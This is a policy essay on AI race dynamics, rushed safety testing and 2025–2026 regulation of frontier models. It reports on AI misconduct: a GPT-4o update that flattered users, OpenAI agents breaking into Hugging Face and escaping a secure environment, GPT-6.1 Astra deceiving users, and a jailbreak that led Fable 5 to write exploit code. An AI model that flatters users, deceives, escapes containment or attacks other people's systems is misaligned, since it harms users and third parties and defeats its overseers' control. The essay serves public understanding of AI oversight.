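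A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the two-firm game, making firms pay for more of the harm solved the problem. Here it would help much less, because the winning team already loses everything in a disaster. A team that thinks losing to a rival would be just as bad has little reason to be cautious.

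The most surprising result is about information. Setting μ to 2 in the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions, because cutting them would raise the chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each team learns its own capability, the weaker ones cut their precautions to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind.

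In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if each team knows both capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

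AI companies publish test scores with each major release, and independent testers soon rank the new model against its rivals, so the real industry is closer to the race model's case of public information than to its case of ignorance. The race model is therefore a reason to worry about close races, but a poor reason to keep safety tests secret, because the information in it concerns capability. In the repeated version of the two-firm game, firms can keep testing because each knows that its rival has tested its product properly. The race model also ends after one race with one winner, whereas real companies have released dozens of AI models and none has won outright.

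People seem to respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

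The researchers had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people who dislike risk would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis, they found that a player's odds of making an unsafe move nearly doubled after the opponent made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. These findings are tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis, and the players were not running companies. But they suggest that when a company can see that it is losing, a bigger penalty may change its behaviour less than the two-firm game predicts.

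### Reports of shortened tests, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, hoping to take customers from Google. That April the *New York Times* reported an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote that it would be a fatal mistake to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run because it started first.

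In long conversations, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited their length within two weeks. Schillace was right that the company could correct this sort of fault later, but Google kept most of the search market, so the head start was worth much less than the email suggested. In the two-firm game, a company that wrongly expects a payoff of 70 for being first will skip a test it should have run.

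OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, had left in May. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites his complaint that the company had put new products ahead of safety.

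In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

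OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made the process faster. That is a reasonable defence for exam questions, which a computer can set and mark in hours, but a weaker one for experiments with people, such as those that check whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, because better software doesn't make people work faster. A GPT-4 tester quoted in the same story said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. To find them in a week, testers would have to work about eight times as fast.

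These reports come mostly from unnamed people inside or close to one company, and people who are unhappy with a decision are more likely to talk to journalists. The reports are good evidence that testers felt hurried, but they do not establish that longer testing would have stopped the release of any OpenAI model.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 release of an update to GPT-4o is easier to judge because the company published its own account of the mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update reached the public. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

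OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour answers that agree with the user. The update's changes each looked helpful on their own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

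In the company's review, the new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, whose job is to talk to a model and judge how it behaves, said it "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically named flattery in this round of testing. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company decided that a few people's unease was not enough reason to hold back an update with good scores, and released it.

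OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, use of the model had made it clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account does not mention rivals, and the pressure here was different from that in the two-firm game. The user trial measured whether people liked the product, which is also what keeps them paying for it, so a model that flatters users does well. Such a test can find faults that annoy customers, but it will tend to let through faults they enjoy, even harmful ones. Competition makes this worse if people switch to whichever chatbot pleases them most.

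The episode also supports learning from use, because real users revealed in two days what the tests had missed. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and accepted that real use would still reveal problems its tests didn't catch.

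### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several developers' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally commits the company not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But in April 2025 the company added an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

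Before using this exception, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

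Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. According to *TIME*, it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards in place, and promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that some precautions achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

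OpenAI's exception relaxes a strict promise if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's newer wording gives it more freedom, because it has no duty to delay if it is in second place. Google's version left the condition vague. Each company decides for itself whether its condition is met, and it may be hard to tell who is leading a close race.

Such clauses make sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack, a second company that blocks the same help will inconvenience its honest customers and stop few criminals. But a rival's poor safeguards do not justify weaker controls against accidents, because each careless company adds to the total risk. Suppose two companies each run agents with a 10 per cent chance of breaking into somebody else's computers. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one break-in is 19 per cent, compared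 with 10 per cent if only one company runs such agents.

Publishing the clause could also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, much as the threat of later punishment keeps firms testing in the repeated game. But a company considering cutting its own safeguards may expect the others to follow soon, and so no longer fear the embarrassment of being the only one.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models it planned to release next. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at that point, while the company used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great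 cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also reported that the programs that watch its agents for dangerous behaviour use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. A company that monitors all its work in this way can therefore do about 17 per cent less of it (1 − 1/1.2) than a rival that has the same number of chips and does not monitor its agents. This is a considerable disadvantage when competition is close, and OpenAI accepted it although no law required it to.

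The company slowed down after an accident, though, so the case is closer to the post-incident model than to testing first. The pause was also brief, as OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. *Fortune* reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure environment. News that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra followed two days later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI has an interest in making that claim, but the shelved model gives it some support.

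During the same weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had confirmed their departure by 1 October, when CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted it as saying they had handled information outside its procedures. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details of what the three had done.

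The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly.

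Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. A company has good reasons to control information about its models, since thieves and rivals want it. But outside investigators need the same information, and companies cannot agree on how to monitor AI if their staff are afraid to discuss it. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a researcher who is unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell METR less.

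The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would do so. OpenAI therefore continued to cooperate with METR after the dismissals, whatever the reason for them.

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some performance for safety in an even more competitive part of the market. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

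The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. The precaution seems to have lost Moonshot little business, because few customers choose a model for its ability to attack networks, and by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Competition does not prevent a precaution like this one, which removes an ability that most customers don't want. A three-month delay for testing would be a harder choice, because every customer would notice it.

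### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

The obvious solution to the two-firm game is for both firms to agree to test. In September 2026 the leading American developers moved toward such an agreement, and some of their customers sued them within a week.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,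 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, the law that protects competition. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is the reason for an agreement in the two-firm game, and in court it could help show that the companies had a motive to make one.

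American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed, and courts have held that similar behavior by rivals does not by itself prove one. Four executives could publicly support the same idea without having promised each other anything. It is also unclear whether any of the companies slowed down because of what the others said, since OpenAI had announced its own pause in August.

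If there was an agreement, safety may be a weaker defence than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this because competitors may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, a judgement only Congress can make.

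Courts have reason to be wary of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay controls that each might otherwise have raced to introduce. The companies settled without admitting it. To outsiders, the programme would have looked like cooperation on a public problem. AI developers could similarly use a shared safety timetable to protect themselves from a faster newcomer. In the two-firm game, an agreement to test raises each firm's profit by 5, as a cartel would. If each untested model does harm of 60 and its maker pays only 10, the agreement also spares other people harm of 50 per model, or 100 in total. A court might therefore find it hard to tell whether the firms agreed for profit or for safety.

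The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. They can probably share a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, since each remains free to release whenever it likes. Agreeing on a common minimum test is riskier because it delays products, although the companies would still compete to pass it quickly. An agreement to release no major model before a certain date would be the hardest to defend, since it limits what customers can buy whether or not a model is dangerous. The risk of agreeing to test for longer falls between those last two, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

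Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, and his essay asked the American government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

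OpenAI has continued to propose cooperation since the suit. In October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures to change the companies' incentives. On 30 November OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

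## What governments require before release

A law that requires every AI developer to test its models avoids the antitrust problem, because the companies do not have to agree among themselves. By December 2026 several governments had adopted rules for frontier models, but these differ widely. Some require developers to publish their safety plans, however weak, while others require them to look for dangers and reduce them. Some governments instead seek access to a model so that their own staff can test it, and a few forbid release without permission.

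| Demand | Rule | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Testing | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
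| Access for a government tester | US Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, framework finished in August | None |
| Permission | China's registration of public AI services | In force since August 2023 | The service cannot legally open to the public |

Only a rule that requires government permission before release is approval regulation in the full sense. In China, companies must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says this gives the government a veto over which AI products people can use and what content those products may provide. It warns that any government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The FDA has had similar power over drug companies since 1938, but a statute specifies what companies must prove, and they can challenge the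 agency's decisions in court.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

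A developer could publish an alarming summary and release the model the same day without breaking this law. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable and also gives it a reason to promise less. The $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in that much in less than half an hour.

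SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's agents met that definition when they attacked Hugging Face, and the Medicare breach probably did not meet it.

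New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to a disclosure law much like California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

Both states use computing power to decide which developers to cover. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train capable models with less of it.

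The federal government would prefer that states not regulate AI. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a law firm's briefing, describes a December 2025 order on pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so companies still have to obey the states' laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

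### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

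The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the developer still judges its own evidence first.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and generally must bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and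 found none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

European lawmakers have postponed a different part of the Act, which requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to check before sale that the systems meet its requirements. Those checks would have caught some faults like the one in the biased health-risk score, if suppliers had asked the right questions. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay the duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models,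 so Europe is regulating the most capable models sooner than ordinary software such as hiring tools.

### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office and promised to leave the industry alone. Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

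The order told officials to develop a secret set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government access to the model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early, such as companies that run power grids or banks.

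The access period in the order is up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though people often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may have to wait longer. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the limit in an earlier draft was 90 days, which industry representatives said would slow their releases.

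The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly. Under its terms, nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance". On paper, it is much weaker than pre-deployment analysis, since a developer may decline to take part or release the model whatever the tests find. It is also narrow. A test that looked only at hacking might have raised no concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it deceived users.

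The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists further problems. The tests achieve little if big developers don't take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The order provides no new money. Storing confidential details about the most powerful models on government computers could also make them a target for spies.

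### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

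At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this account is right, the technique gave attackers no new capabilities.

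The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and set by statute. It said that treating such a narrow weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has since begun drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on the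 first measure. The company has an interest in a scale that gives that result, but a published scale would at least let others dispute the score.

The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but it had never used one so broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules "a strained fit". The department has said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist does not count as releasing them. In May 2025 it had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

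American officials had therefore been able to examine Fable before release, but had no agreed standard for when to block it. They intervened only after hundreds of millions of people could use it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the event. The intervention did improve on the usual post-incident model in one respect, because officials acted on a reported weakness before anyone had shown that it had done harm. Outsiders cannot judge whether the weakness justified a recall, because nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

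### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models two weeks after the directive. It had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". RANE also warns that holding back American models could help Chinese rivals. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch.

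Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that talks on the next steps were under way. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

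By September, groups on both the left and right were calling for publication of the government's AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. Large companies that have read the rules can design their tests around them, which gives them an advantage over small companies that have to guess what the rules require. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still not public.

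The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The full argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

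Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But officials set the standard, help choose who gets a model early, and have in effect decided when the public may have it. The Fable directive showed other companies what could happen if they displeased the government. OpenAI then agreed to a request it was formally free to refuse, and waited for clearance. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited launch.

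Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system by this order, which invokes no statute that would support one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a developer could rationally comply with a request even if it expected to win in court, because the ruling might come months later, after its rivals had released newer models. In the two-firm game, arriving second reduced a firm's payoff by 20, and a lawsuit could easily reduce it by more.

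"Licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 case, since OpenAI held back a finished product until the government agreed. It fits the Fable case less well, because Anthropic had already released the model without needing anyone's consent. Two cases in one month also do not show that officials now decide on every major release. "Shadow AI policy", the looser phrase that Axios' *AI+ Government* uses for these company-by-company interventions, may be more accurate.

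Conner worries mainly about abuse. An administration could delay one company's model and clear a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and nobody outside would know. These examples are hypothetical, but some people suspected that the June directive was a punishment, because the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models. A published reason would have helped settle the matter. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

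### What a secret test can do

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and criminals would learn which attacks worry the government. Unlike an inquiry after a disaster, a secret test can stop a dangerous release, and it can do so as effectively as a public test if somebody acts on the result.

But a secret test doesn't spread lessons across an industry the way inquiries and published approvals can. Every airline can learn from a published crash report. If the NSA finds a dangerous weakness in one company's model and tells only that company, others may release models with the same weakness. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could solve part of this problem if they share them widely.

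Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the test's errors. Economists could study the FDA's mistakes because they knew which drugs it had approved, and when. Without a list of the models the NSA has examined and its decisions, no one outside the agency can tell whether its errors are usually false alarms or missed hazards, and the agency has little reason to find out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a further weakness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with the government still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they take no money from AI developers.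 But they depend on the Defense Department for contracts, so they would be less independent of the officials they were checking than of the AI companies.

The Federation also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The case for secrecy is weakest here, because knowing why one hospital qualifies for early access and another does not would hardly help an attacker. The government could publish how many models it had tested, how long each test took and what kind of danger it looked for, while keeping the tasks secret. Outsiders could not reproduce a test result from this information, but they could see whether the government treated companies alike.

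*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that a government able to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold has built the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system, even though the order rules one out. Good tests would be useful under any future law. According to the Congressional Research Service, some bills already in Congress would require evaluation before release. Congress would have to decide how much of the secret standard a company could see before being judged by it.

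### California's suit against OpenAI

California, meanwhile, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a break-in its agents had already carried out at Hugging Face. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result.

The word "foreseeable" makes the case depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI had seen its agents break into one of its own systems weeks before the attack, which helps the state. The company can answer that it paused some tests and repaired the flaw, and that no one had seen hundreds of agents cooperate like this before. A court would have to consider whether those steps were careful enough.

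A lawsuit can uncover what METR's investigation could not, because the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify. Much of this evidence may become public at trial. The state can also sue even if the direct victim prefers not to, which removes one of Shavell's objections to relying on liability.

The suit cannot undo the break-in, and a judgment may take years. A settlement could come sooner but leave the main facts undisclosed. The prospect of such suits may still affect other developers' behaviour earlier, since they now know that a state may hold them responsible for what an agent does during a test.

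### How much evidence lawmakers should wait for

California nearly had a stronger law two years earlier. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

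Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. A small specialised model used in a hospital might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails. His objection was sound, although SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so those whose models are covered unnecessarily face a smaller burden.

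After the veto, several researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that lawmakers should rely on credible evidence of risk and that policy should help produce more of it. They favoured evaluations before release, more disclosure and monitoring for harm, so they were not asking governments to wait for a disaster.

The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that standards should come from practitioners and be "refined by experience rather than conjecture". It warns that government vetting would protect large companies from new competitors, but admits that learning from outcomes is slower and messier. This position is close to Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, and both work only if the failures stay small.

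Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that setting the standard of proof too high leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Existing evidence is better for harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies hold much of the other evidence and can choose what to publish. A legislature that waits for proof before regulating may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies won't disclose unless regulation requires it.

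Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay rules, and that asbestos factory owners benefited from the same standard of proof. They conclude that regulation should first aim to find out more, and list 15 ways to do so, including incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

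The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they would accept, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Cigarette makers had decades of data on smokers and disputed what it meant, while there is no similar record for the worst AI risks. Many of the researchers who want better evidence also have nothing to gain from delay. The argument about who holds the evidence is stronger because it would apply even if every company were honest.

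The amount of evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. For example, a reporting rule that costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster is worth having if the chance without the rule is above 0.2 per cent. A delay that costs $1 billion and has the same effect is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent. A legislature could reasonably require reporting on suspicion but want much better evidence before imposing the delay. By this reasoning, a lack of evidence could have justified Newsom's rejection of some of SB 1047's restrictions, but not his rejection of its outside audits, which would have produced evidence.

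Bommasani and colleagues and Casper and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, including testing before release and reporting afterwards. They differ more in what they fear, with Bommasani and colleagues worried about badly aimed laws and Casper and colleagues about endless delay. Their disagreement matters most when a government can refuse permission to release a model, because a refusal can seriously harm a company and its users. A government that wants this power needs evidence that its test can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. To get that evidence it must first test many models, and it must make the results public to convince anyone else.
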